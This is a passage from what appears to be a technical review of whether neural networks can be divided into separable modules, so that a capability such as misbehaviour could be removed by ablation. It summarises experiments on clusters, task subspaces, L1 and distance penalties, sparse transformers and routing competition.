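Clusters of weights matter for containment only if they do separate jobs. The 2020 paper tested this on a clothing classifier trained with dropout and divided into ten clusters, by disabling the part of each cluster that lies in a single layer. A part counted as important if it held at least 5 per cent of the layer's units, and if disabling it reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than disabling any of 100 random sets of the same size. Several parts met these conditions. Many others were too small, or disabling them had a statistically clear effect of less than one point.

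Disabling two parts together gives some information about how they depend on each other. Suppose disabling either an early part or a later part alone harms performance, but disabling the early one does no further harm once the later one is off. Then the early part probably affects the answer only through the later one. The experiments found links of this kind between parts of the same cluster, as one would expect if clusters were real units of processing. But the experiments do not identify what any cluster computes, and the paper warns against taking the method as assurance that a system is safe.

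Hod and colleagues measured both the damage from silencing a cluster and the cluster's coherence, or how far its units respond to the same thing. In one test of coherence, they used gradient descent to generate an image that maximised the activation of all the units in a cluster. Clusters usually responded more strongly to their image than random groups of units did to theirs, which suggests that the units in a cluster detect related features. In another test, they silenced a cluster and compared the loss of accuracy across classes. Silencing a cluster devoted to recognising dogs should reduce accuracy on dogs far more than on cars. The clusters showed almost no such specialisation by class, and often less than random groups.

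The importance of the clusters varied between networks too. A score of 1 means that a cluster matters as much as a random group of units of the same size. Clusters averaged 1.21 in a network trained on ImageNet, but 0.68 in a similar network trained on a smaller set of photographs, where silencing a typical cluster did less harm than silencing random units. Hod and colleagues also clustered units by how closely their activities were correlated, and the results were not clearly better, so the weak match between clusters and jobs is not just a result of clustering without using the data.

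Another approach divides the classifier by its outputs. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) ask whether a trained classifier can be replaced by smaller components that each score their own set of classes. They require the components together to agree nearly always with the original on inputs close to a decision boundary, where a slight change in the input changes the predicted class. They don't use overall accuracy as the criterion because two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree on many borderline cases. The components must also be smaller than the original and not overlap too much, because otherwise several copies of the whole network would qualify.

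Language transformers largely met the definition, while vision models often failed it. The failures fit Hod and colleagues' finding that clusters in image networks do not correspond to classes. The successes are harder to interpret because Lee and colleagues construct the components after training, with learned masks and pruning. A success therefore shows that a network can be divided by class, but not that training had already put each class in a separate part.

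### Separate tasks in shared units

A network's functions may be located in individual weights or directions of activity rather than in groups of units. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber looked for functions among individual weights, using masks trained by gradient descent. Saha and colleagues looked among directions of activity, mainly in a type of network that an earlier study had found to lack modules.

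That study, by Yang and colleagues in 2019, used recurrent networks, in which the units' activities at one moment feed back into the same units at the next. A single network learned many tasks modelled on experiments with animals and people. Saha and colleagues trained their own versions, with 256 units and 11 tasks. In the "Anti" task, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In "DM1", it sees two stimuli and must report the direction of the stronger one. The two tasks share no computational requirements.

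Yang and colleagues measured how specialised each unit is from the variance of its activity across trials of each task:

$$\text{FTV} = \frac{\text{Var}_A - \text{Var}_B}{\text{Var}_A + \text{Var}_B}$$

A unit active only in task A scores 1, a unit active only in task B scores −1, and a unit equally variable in both scores 0. Saha and colleagues call a unit specialised if its score is above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning its variance is more than three times as large in one task as in the other. The proportion of specialised units depended heavily on the function each unit applies to its summed input. It was 74 per cent with softplus, a smooth function whose output is never negative, and 30 per cent with tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1. Yang and colleagues had concluded from a similar contrast that tanh networks lack modular structure, but Driscoll and colleagues suggested in 2024 that such networks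 may have structure that doesn't line up with the units.

To test this, Saha and colleagues transform the list of activities $h$ with a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three blocks:

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

The first block is for task A, the second is for task B, and the residual holds everything else. The three definitions of modularity correspond to three kinds of matrix. A permutation only reorders the units, and a rotation keeps the blocks at right angles to one another. A bounded linear map may also stretch and skew the space, as long as the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretch stays below a limit.

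A linear map can sometimes separate variables that a rotation cannot. Suppose one unit has activity $a + b$ and another has activity $b$. A change in $a$ moves only the first unit, while a change in $b$ moves both equally, so the two directions meet at 45 degrees and no rotation can place them on perpendicular axes. A linear map can separate them by subtracting the second activity from the first, which gives $a$, and keeping the second as $b$.

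Saha and colleagues learn $Q$ by gradient descent without changing the network. The training objective requires that a simple readout can solve task A from $z_A$ alone and task B from $z_B$ alone. They then run the whole network on 500 new trials of each task, set one block to zero at every time step, and convert the result back into unit activities. The table gives the double dissociation index, which is the smaller of the two intended accuracy losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones.

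| How the parts are chosen | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Whole units, ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A learned permutation, which searches for a better set of whole units, reached only 0.08 in the tanh network. Yang and colleagues were therefore right that this network lacked specialised units, but that did not mean that its tasks were inseparable. The small fall from 0.73 to 0.70 in the softplus network must come from the fitting or from variation in the test trials, because the permitted linear maps include every rotation and so can't be less capable.

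These scores are for two tasks with nothing in common. Saha and colleagues also paired DM1 with a version that adds a delay between the stimuli, and with one in which the network must ignore a second set of stimuli. The highest index for either pair, at any setting of the linear map, was 0.05 with softplus and 0.002 with tanh, so tasks that used the same core computation did not separate. Eleven tasks form 55 pairs, of which Saha and colleagues report three, so their results don't show how common separable pairs are.

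### Which separations ablation confirmed

The subspaces come from supervised training on two functions that the researchers chose in advance, so a sufficiently flexible map might create a separation that plays no part in the network's computation. Saha and colleagues examined this in ten other tanh networks, which received noisy motion and colour information together and had to report one or the other according to a cue. Neither whole units nor rotations separated the two decisions, but linear maps did. The table gives mean accuracy; guessing would score about 50 per cent.

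| Part removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Residual | 72% | 72% |

The smaller of the two intended losses is 31 points and the larger unintended one is 4, so the index is about 0.28. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.001 on average, and maps learned from shuffled answers scored 0.01. The separation therefore depends on how these networks process motion and colour, not just on the map's flexibility. Bullinaria notes that fully distributed networks can show weak double dissociations, but strong ones seem to require some kind of modularity. Here accuracy on one decision falls almost to chance while the other loses only a few points, which is hard to explain as general damage.

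Saha and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence, from large pretrained models. In image models, they separated content, such as the objects in a scene, from artistic style. In language models with up to 1.5 billion weights, they separated syntax from meaning. Their experiments measure retrieval, although the abstract describes the results as dissociations under ablation. For example, they find each picture's nearest neighbours in one subspace and count how many share its content or style. Their next steps include ablating these subspaces and testing what the model can still do.

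In retrieval tests on one image model, neighbours in the style subspace shared a picture's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did. The ratio was 7 after a rotation and 1.1 for whole units. Random labels produced no separation, and neither did trying to separate a picture's content from its category, which the content determines. ResNet image models were an exception, with little separation at any level.

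Retrieval shows that a subspace carries information, but the model may not use it. In the motion and colour networks, for example, a standard method finds the single direction of activity that best predicts the strength of the motion, and another for colour. Each direction accounts for about three quarters of the variation in its quantity, yet removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The learned maps for image models raise another doubt, because some stretched certain directions about ten thousand times more than others. Retrieval depends on distances, so this stretching can make a faint trace of style dominate even if the model hardly relies on it.

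Ablation experiments support the idea that small recurrent networks contain subspace modules for two pairs of functions. For content and style, or syntax and meaning, it is still unknown whether removing one subspace would disable one ability and spare the other.

### Removing a subspace

Developers can easily remove a group of units by setting its outgoing weights to zero, which leaves the other units as they were. To remove a subspace, they have to work out its contribution to the joint activity and subtract it from every unit involved, because those units also serve other functions.

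Removing a subspace once may not be enough, because each unit applies its activation function separately, which mixes directions again. Suppose two units receive $a + b$ and $a - b$, so that half their sum gives $a$. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, both units output 0.46 after tanh, and half their sum is also 0.46. With $b = 1$, they output 0.91 and −0.46, and half their sum is only 0.22. The direction that carried $a$ alone now depends on $b$ too. If $a$ and $b$ had separate units, tanh would leave them separate. This is one reason to remove a subspace at every time step, as Saha and colleagues do, or at every layer in a transformer.

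Errors in locating the subspace matter too. An ablation leaves behind any part of the function that lies outside the estimated directions, as the failure of the single motion and colour directions shows. When two subspaces meet at a narrow angle, a small error in estimating the direction of one can cause the ablation to remove part of the other, and converting back from a heavily stretched space can magnify such errors. The residual is another source of leakage. In the motion and colour networks, removing it lowered performance by 15 points on both decisions, so it holds or supports information that both use. Removing only the motion subspace leaves that information in place, but removing the residual as well would harm the colour decision.

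Finding the subspace also requires labelled examples of the function to be removed and of a function to be spared. Developers can supply these for motion and colour, but for misbehaviour they can supply examples only of the forms they already recognise. The same limit applies to the search for directions linked to misalignment in finished models. Saha and colleagues also did not train their networks further after an ablation. The units that carried the removed function and the weights that produced it remain, so further training might restore the function unless the ablation continues to be applied.

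## Sparsity and distance penalties under gradient descent

Clune and colleagues found that penalising connections produced modules in evolved networks. Under gradient descent, such a penalty has to be a term in the loss. The L1 penalty is the simplest, but Filan and colleagues found that it had irregular effects on the clusters in image networks. Later experiments have added a distance penalty, or have trained a network on several tasks at once and looked for the weights that each task uses.

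### Units with positions

If two units within a layer of an ordinary network trade places and keep their connections, the network's function and its L1 or L2 penalty stay the same. In a brain, the same exchange would lengthen some fibres and shorten others. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, conjecture that this difference explains why brains are so much more modular than artificial networks.

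Their method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training, therefore gives every unit a position. The units of a layer lie at even intervals along a line, and the lines for successive layers are a fixed distance $y_*$ apart. The loss becomes

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda\Big(\sum_{i,j,k} d_{ijk}\,|w_{ijk}| \;+\; y_*\sum_{i,j} |b_{ij}|\Big).$$

Here $w_{ijk}$ is the weight from unit $j$ in one layer to unit $k$ in layer $i$, and $d_{ijk}$ is the distance between them, measured as the sideways offset plus $y_*$. The biases $b_{ij}$ are constants that the network adds to each unit's sum. If $y_*$ is 0.1, a connection with a sideways offset of 0.9 adds ten times as much to the penalty as an equally strong one that goes straight up. If the layers have no width, every connection has the same length and the formula reduces to an ordinary L1 penalty.

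Gradient descent is bad at improving a layout. Suppose a useful unit is at the wrong end of its layer. To move its function to the other end, gradient descent would have to build up a second unit there, and until that unit worked, its connections would add to the penalty without reducing the error. The method avoids this problem by swapping units directly. Every 200 steps, it takes the units with the most total connection weight in each layer and swaps each one with the unit in the same layer that lowers the penalty most, if any swap would lower it. The units keep their connections when they move, so the network's outputs don't change.

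In one task, the network receives four numbers between −1 and 1 and has to compute

$$y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4), \qquad y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3.$$

The two outputs have no inputs in common, but the inputs start out interleaved. The method can reorder the inputs and the outputs as well as the hidden units, so the starting order need not prevent a split. After 20,000 training steps, the network consisted of two parallel parts, one for $x_1$ and $x_3$ and the other for $x_2$ and $x_4$. This parallels the retina result, but Liu and colleagues identified the parts from a drawing of the connections rather than by disabling each part. The weakest connections are too thin to see in the drawing.

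On a similar task with the outputs $x_1x_4 + x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_4 - x_2x_3$, L1 alone made the network fairly sparse but not modular. Adding the distance term and the swaps produced two parallel modules. The test error was then lower than with L1 alone and slightly higher than with no penalty.

Liu and colleagues disabled modules in a network that had learned addition modulo 59 (the remainder when a sum is divided by 59). Its wiring formed three separate branches. The full network was always right, but disabling one branch reduced accuracy to 15, 29 or 34 per cent, depending on the branch. They conclude that the branches vote on the answer and that the network needs all three to be reliable. The distance penalty had therefore separated the wiring without giving each branch a function that could be removed on its own, much as in Béna and Goodman's sparsely linked groups.

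The penalty usually made predictions somewhat worse. The error rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074 in the task with independent outputs, and about elevenfold on another formula, though from a very low level. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent. Liu and colleagues caution that these are toy problems and that the method may not work at larger scale.

### Sparse groups and groups close together

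In a follow-up, *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of distance from that of sparsity. They trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks from Yang and colleagues (2019), with 400 hidden units placed on a 20-by-20 grid. They compared no penalty, L1 alone, and L1 with the distance term and swaps. They then sorted the units into functional groups by how much each unit's activity varied in each task.

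To test whether units in the same functional group were also close together on the grid, they counted isolated units, which are units with none of their eight neighbours in the same group. They compared this count with counts from 10,000 random rearrangements of the units that mattered for the tasks. The functional groups were clearly more compact than in the random rearrangements with the distance term, but not with L1 alone or no penalty.

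The L1 result is unsurprising, because a unit's position has no effect on an L1 penalty. It doesn't show that the functional groups under L1 were any less specialised. Compactness doesn't in itself matter for containment, because developers can disable any list of units, wherever they are. Fewer connections between the groups would help. In the network with the distance term, strong connections were mostly short, apart from a second cluster of longer ones that Liu, Khona and colleagues think join different modules. They did not ablate the groups, so it is unclear whether removing one would do less damage to the others' tasks than it would under L1.

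Gathering the groups in space caused little loss of accuracy beyond that caused by sparsity. On the square grid, the distance term gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active units than L1 did. When the units lay along a line, or when the network had to learn 84 harder tasks, the two penalties gave about the same trade-off.

### Five rules in one network

*Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) used no distance penalty and looked for modules by function. Its main network receives two whole numbers, $a$ and $b$, each written as seven binary digits. From a random start, it learns five rules jointly: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. Each rule has its own block of seven output units, which give the last seven binary digits of the answer. The network has three hidden layers of 300 units each and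 194,700 weights in total.

To find out which weights a rule uses, they silence one weight at a time and measure how far the rule's outputs move. For rule $r$ and weight $q$, the score is

$$S_{r,q} = \text{mean over inputs of } \big\lVert f_r(x) - f_r^{(-q)}(x) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $f_r(x)$ is the rule's output block and $f_r^{(-q)}(x)$ is the same block with the weight silenced. In each weight matrix, they select the quarter of the weights with the highest scores for the rule and drop any whose score is practically zero. They then silence every other weight at once and test what the remaining sub-network can do.

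Without a penalty, the selected quarter of the weights only partly preserved its rule. A weak L1 penalty improved this considerably with a sub-network of about the same size. At a penalty strength of 5, the sub-networks were much smaller and still performed their own rules almost as well as the full network did. Performance on the other rules fell. (Strengths here are on a scale of their own. A strength of 5 means that the loss includes the average absolute weight of each matrix, multiplied by one.)

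They also measured how exclusively the important weights in each layer serve one rule. Let $p_r$ be the share of a weight's importance that belongs to rule $r$, after adjusting for the size of each rule's outputs and ignoring rules for which the weight was not selected. With five rules, the weight's specialisation is

$$z = \frac{\sum_r p_r^2 - \tfrac15}{1 - \tfrac15}.$$

A weight that matters equally to all five rules scores 0, one that matters equally to two scores 0.375, and one that matters to a single rule scores 1. A layer's score is the average of its weights' scores, with more important weights counting for more.

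In the weights leading into the last hidden layer, the median score over 30 networks was 0.277 after training without a penalty. At strength 5, it was 0.883, which is what a weight would score with about 95 per cent of its importance in one rule and the rest in another. The specialisation developed gradually, from 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the data to 0.883 after 5,000. Doubling the penalty to 10 gave 0.874, so the effect had levelled off. (For these scores over time, Shi and colleagues estimated each weight's importance from gradients, which is faster than silencing the weights individually.)

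The weights in earlier layers were less specialised. Those into the second hidden layer reached intermediate scores, and those into the first remained only weakly specialised, with many serving several rules. Shi and colleagues test each sub-network by keeping it and silencing the rest, but containment requires that silencing one sub-network leave the other four rules intact. A sub-network that includes shared early weights can pass the first test and fail the second, because deleting those weights would damage every rule that uses them.

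Separation was also incomplete in a related experiment that they did run. They trained networks with extra weight on one rule's errors and compared each sub-network's accuracy on its own rule with its average accuracy on the other four, both relative to the full network. The gap was between 0.16 and 0.19 when the extra weight was on $ab$ or $a(a+b)$, and much smaller when it was on either of the squares. Accuracy is the share of binary digits that are right, and random guessing gets about half of them, so the gap could not be near 1. Even so, these sub-networks kept a good deal of their accuracy on rules they were not selected for.

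Another experiment gives better evidence that the sub-networks are usable parts. Shi and colleagues took the sub-network for addition, converted its outputs back into binary digits, and fed them together with $a$ into the sub-network for multiplication. The pair computed $a(a+b)$ without further training. In networks trained at strengths 5 and 10, the pair was at least as accurate as the full network on that rule. The multiplication sub-network can therefore also work on inputs from another sub-network. The method also extracted selective sub-networks for logical rules, for arithmetic on images of digits, and from a very small transformer, although the drop in performance on the other rules varied from task to task.

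### Why L1 can isolate a task's weights

Replacing the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty of the same strength produced larger sub-networks that performed their own rules less well, and made the later layers less specialised. A penalty on the square root of each weight's size, which like L1 pushes small weights to exactly zero, worked about as well as L1.

A single weight shows why. Suppose that the prediction error alone would be lowest if the weight were $c$, and that the error grows as $\tfrac12 (w-c)^2$ when the weight moves away from it. Adding each penalty and finding the new minimum gives, for positive $c$,

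$$w_{\text{L1}} = \max(c - \lambda,\, 0), \qquad w_{\text{L2}} = \frac{c}{1 + 2\lambda}.$$

Suppose a rule needs one connection, with $c = 1$, and another helps it only slightly through a chance correlation, with $c = 0.05$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, L1 sets them to 0.9 and 0, and L2 sets them to 0.83 and 0.042. Under L2, the needed connection is still 20 times as strong as the accidental one, as it was without the penalty. In a large network, thousands of such small connections can link every rule to every unit, and no obvious threshold separates them from the connections that matter. L1 removes the small connections, which leaves a gap between zero and the strengths of the connections that matter.

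Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with many weights and tasks. L1 recovers exactly the set of weights each task needs if those weights are large enough, the noise is small enough, and the signals a task needs are not too closely correlated with those it doesn't. They point out that the proof doesn't cover the training of a real network. The last condition could also fail in practice. If two units carry nearly the same signal, the penalty may keep the wrong one.

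They suggest that this condition may explain the difference between early and late layers. Every rule starts from the same 14 binary digits, and the signals for different rules may become distinct enough to separate only after several layers. A further reason is that an L1 penalty can favour sharing. If three rules need the same intermediate quantity, one shared unit needs fewer incoming weights than three separate ones. Sparsity should therefore separate tasks only where they need different computations, which fits Saha and colleagues' failure to separate tasks that share a core computation.

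### The part played by separate outputs

The late layers may have specialised partly because each rule has its own output units, so every weight in the final matrix affects only one rule. Suppose an L1 penalty removes most of those weights, and a unit in the last hidden layer keeps only its connections to the outputs for addition. Every weight leading into that unit then affects only addition, even if the earlier computation is otherwise unchanged. Specialisation could spread backwards from the outputs in this way and would be strongest in the last hidden layer, where Shi and colleagues found it.

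Separate outputs alone are not enough, since the networks without a penalty also had them and scored only 0.277. But the experiments don't show whether L1 would have the same effect without separate outputs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they specified both the rules and the outputs, and leave open whether similar sub-networks would form when tasks are implicit. Tasks are usually implicit in a language model, which uses the same output vocabulary for arithmetic, medical advice and abuse, and nothing in its training text marks where one task ends and another begins. The networks in the experiments are also tiny compared with language models, and the difference in size alone could keep the result from carrying over.

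### Sparse language models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI ran the closest test in language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code and limited the number of nonzero weights directly instead of adding a penalty. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

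They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and channels, that could still perform it with everything else fixed at its average activity. The circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same loss on its training text. Every task here uses the same output vocabulary, so sparsity can yield compact circuits without separate output blocks.

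Gao and colleagues also found that performance on a task collapsed when they ablated its circuit and left the rest of the model intact. The circuits are therefore both sufficient and necessary for their tasks, which is more than Shi and colleagues showed for theirs. But these tests don't establish whether performance on the other 19 tasks holds up after the ablation, so they are not a double dissociation.

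The connections of individual circuits suggest that some could not be removed without affecting the rest of the model. The circuit for quotation marks needs nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head later copies this information to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so most of their connections are not part of the circuit. A circuit that counts nested brackets uses six channels with 283 such connections. Gao and colleagues report that concepts are often still spread over several units that also have other functions, especially in the more complex tasks.

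In a later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined what single weights do across all kinds of text, not just in chosen tasks. They switched off one weight at a time and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for where the weight matters, such as "after verbs of speaking". A rule passed if switching the weight back on only where the rule applied undid at least three quarters of the damage, and switching it back on only everywhere else undid at most a quarter. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose rule passed reliably on new text.

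| Model | Training | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | Sparse | 15% |
| Model of simple stories | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Same architecture, same stories | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, trained on general text | Dense | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison, because they differ only in sparsity. Weights with a reliable rule were about six times as common in the sparse one. A weight that matters only in one kind of context is a good candidate for removal, because removing it should do little harm in other contexts. Even in the sparse models, however, most of the remaining weights had no such rule. Some may have one that the language model did not find, and others may take part in several unrelated computations.

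Sparsity has far greater drawbacks in these models than in the small networks. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse transformer needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as a dense one of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks. For a model with a fixed total number of weights, making it sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Adding more weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones constant improved both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to train leading models this way.

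They propose a use that takes less compute, which is to train a small sparse model alongside an existing dense one on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception. Learned translations called bridges convert each layer's activity from one model to the other. In a first trial, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar intervention on a second task had a weaker effect. The translated change is a direction in the dense model's joint activity, so this method could help locate a subspace there, but it doesn't make the dense model more modular.

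## Divisions built into the architecture

With an L1 penalty, training determines which units end up strongly connected. Designers can instead fix the groups before training and restrict the connections between them or the inputs each group processes. This guarantees that the network has parts, but not that the parts do separate jobs, because the loss is the same whichever group does the work unless designers add a term for specialisation.

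### Two groups and a narrow channel

The two dense groups in Béna and Goodman's network need to send each other only one bit, yet they specialised only when very few links joined them. With 25 units per group, a Q of 0.4 still leaves about 69 of the 625 possible links in each direction. In the 2021 study, which used larger groups, two of the three measures began to rise only when there were fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible links in each direction. The third rose substantially once there were fewer than about 1,100.

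The latest version of the work uses three measures, probing, ablation and correlation, to compare how strongly a group is associated with its own digit and with the other group's digit. In probing, Béna and Goodman freeze the network and train a separate readout to name each digit from one group's activity. In ablation, they train a readout on the activity of both groups, silence one group, and measure how much worse the readout becomes. For correlation, they hold one digit fixed, vary the other, and measure how similar the group's activity stays.

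Probing can easily give misleading results. In the 2021 study, Béna and Goodman found that a retrained readout could name the digits very accurately even when the groups had random connections, because the groups' activity still contained so much of the image. They therefore passed each group's output through a layer of only five units, which can carry a digit's identity but little else. They turned each measure $M$ into a score,

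$$\text{specialisation} = \frac{M_{\text{own}} - M_{\text{other}}}{M_{\text{own}} + M_{\text{other}}},$$

so a group that scores 0.9 on its own digit and 0.3 on the other has a specialisation of 0.5.

The newer experiments test when specialisation does appear. One condition is that the two sub-tasks are independent. When Béna and Goodman made the two digits equal more often, specialisation disappeared, because each group's own digit was then good evidence about the other digit. Specialisation grew stronger when they replaced the digits with letters and gave each group a different set.

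Scarce resources also favoured specialisation. When each group received only its own digit, the number of links between the groups mattered most. When both groups received both digits, specialisation was weaker and depended mainly on group size, appearing at about the size where a single group was too small to recognise both digits. Transformers lack two of the conditions that favoured specialisation in these small networks, because parallel components all read the same residual stream and the topics in ordinary text are far from independent.

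The groups also specialised more when they shared an output than when each had its own and the more confident one decided. With separate outputs, one group often ends up making all the decisions. It then has to recognise both digits, because the right answer is sometimes one and sometimes the other. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that one group deciding while the other supplies context is also a division of labour, but their measures don't detect it.

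Specialisation also changed while the network was processing a single pair of digits. It collapsed as soon as the groups began to communicate if they had many links, and it kept falling if the images were noisy, because each exchange brought more information. Ablating a group early in the computation may therefore remove different functions than ablating it late.

Other constraints on preset groups have produced clearer divisions. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a network with two preset groups of units, trained on a memory task with two independent channels. The groups' units responded to a mixture of both channels until training also minimised the mutual information between the groups, a measure of how well one group's activity predicts the other's. In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as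 an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) required each unit to be either excitatory or inhibitory, and training determined which. In a small decision task, the units formed two blocks with mostly excitation inside and inhibition between them.

### Penalising weights between blocks

Rather than set the number of links in advance, designers can penalise the weights that cross a boundary. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divide the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix into $k$ blocks and define clusterability as the share of squared weight that stays inside a block:

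$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same block}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

$C$ is about $1/k$ if the weights have no relation to the blocks, and 1 if the blocks are completely separate. In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the two blocks found by a clustering algorithm had a $C$ of only about 0.6, compared with the 0.5 expected by chance.

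Golechha and colleagues then add a term to the loss that rewards a high $C$. Most of their experiments use four equal, arbitrarily assigned blocks. Starting from blocks found by the clustering algorithm gave no lasting advantage. The added term makes networks separable. For example, a one-layer transformer solved modular addition perfectly with every component fully divided into blocks.

To look for specialisation, they disabled each block in turn, and also ran the network with only that block active. In the divided CIFAR-10 network, one block was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But networks trained without the extra term also had blocks that specialised by class. Almost any division of these networks would have produced a block that mattered more for some classes than for others, so the comparison with an undivided network is essential.

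The results for language models were no better. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on chemistry questions, the blocks hardly specialised by category with or without the extra term, and the divided model performed worse. In a divided version of GPT-2, an older and smaller model, usually only one or two of the four blocks could make a given prediction alone, whereas in the ordinary version three or four often could. In a separate test, single blocks of the divided GPT-2 failed on 80 per cent of the samples. The lower redundancy is compatible with specialisation, but the blocks did not correspond to any identifiable task.

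Division did make circuits smaller. Golechha and colleagues removed connections from the CIFAR-10 networks one by one, as long as this didn't affect recognition of a given class. The remaining circuits had on average 61.25 per cent more parameters in the ordinary network than in the divided one. The extra term acts against only 1,024 connections in a network of 271,424 parameters, so deleting those connections can't account for the difference. The circuits must also have changed in other ways. A smaller circuit is easier to study, but it may still share units with other circuits, as those in Gao and colleagues' sparse models often do.

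They suggest that their blocks may be at the wrong level of detail. Another possible reason is that the term applies to only one matrix at a time. For blocks to continue through several layers, the output groups of one matrix must match the input groups of the next. Other parts of a transformer can also still mix what the blocks keep apart.

### Groups that compete for inputs

A different approach restricts which group processes an input and leaves the weights unconstrained. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) divides a layer of an image classifier into modules and keeps only one active for each image. The network computes the activity of the whole layer, then sets every module to zero except the one with the greatest total activity. The classification error changes only that module's part of the layer.

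The danger is that one module wins every time. A module that responds slightly more strongly at the start receives more images, so it also receives more training, which makes it stronger still. To prevent this, Rossigneux and Haroun convert the modules' activities for image $x$ into probabilities $q(x)$ and add a routing term to the loss:

$$\text{routing loss} = \text{mean of } H(q(x)) \;-\; H(\text{mean of } q(x)).$$

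$H$ is entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal and zero when one of them is 1. With two modules, if every image gives each module a probability of 0.5, both terms are 0.69 and the routing loss is 0. If every image goes to the first module, both terms are 0 and the loss is also 0. If half the images go to each module with certainty, the loss is −0.69. The loss is therefore lowest when each image is clearly assigned to one module and the modules are used equally overall. The term doesn't use the class labels, so any match between modules and classes has to come from learning the task.

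Rossigneux and Haroun measure this match by the mutual information between an image's class and its module. It is 0 if the choice of module is unrelated to class. With four modules, it reaches 1.39 if all images of a class go to the same module and the modules share the images equally. They also assign each class to the module it uses most, disable each module in turn, and subtract the drop in accuracy on other classes from the drop on the module's own classes. The table gives results on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

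| Training | Accuracy | Class information, second hidden layer | Ablation gap, second hidden layer | Ablation gap, third hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 | 10.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Reward for weights inside blocks | 57.7% | 0.05 | 21.9 points | 13.9 points |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.65 | 11.0 points | 18.2 points |

The second row is Rossigneux and Haroun's version of Golechha and colleagues' method. It yielded hardly more class information than ordinary training, which agrees with the original finding. Accuracy fell by about one point, the same as with competition, so accuracy is not a reason to prefer either method.

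Competition greatly raised class information, but in the second hidden layer the ablation gap was almost the same as in the ordinary network. Disabling a module there lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on its own classes and 11.4 on the others, compared with 32.2 and 21.6 in the ordinary network. Competition nearly halved the damage to other classes, but it also reduced the damage to the module's own classes. In the third layer, competition produced the largest gap. The blocks in the second row also had large gaps, but the classes were divided very unevenly among them. In the third layer, the division was as uneven as if fewer than two blocks had been used equally.

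These results show only modest containment. Average accuracy was about 58 per cent, so the network kept much of its ability to recognise a module's own classes even after losing 22 or 27 points on them. Only one module is active at a time, so disabling one should have little effect on images that use another. The losses on other classes suggest that many of their images also used the disabled module. Soft boundaries may contribute, since a unit in this version can belong partly to two neighbouring modules.

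A control experiment by Rossigneux and Haroun shows that modules can specialise without becoming independent. They trained a network with the same routing loss but left all its modules active. The most active module still matched the image's class, but accuracy fell when they kept only that module at test time. During training, each module had been able to rely on the others. Judged by activity alone, these modules would have counted as specialised, although they could not work by themselves.

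Classes from the same broader category, such as dogs or vehicles, also shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. Networks with more modules tended to split the coarser groups further. Forcing a choice in the first hidden layer lowered accuracy, while forcing one in later layers slightly raised it in the single runs that Rossigneux and Haroun report. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that the weights in late layers are the most specialised. Most of the experiments use a small convolutional network and divide only one layer.

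### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Many large language models contain preset groups of units that receive different inputs. In a mixture-of-experts model, several smaller MLPs, called experts, replace the single MLP in a transformer layer. A router selects a few of them for each token. Developers use this design for efficiency, since the model can have a very large number of weights while using only a fraction of them at a time.

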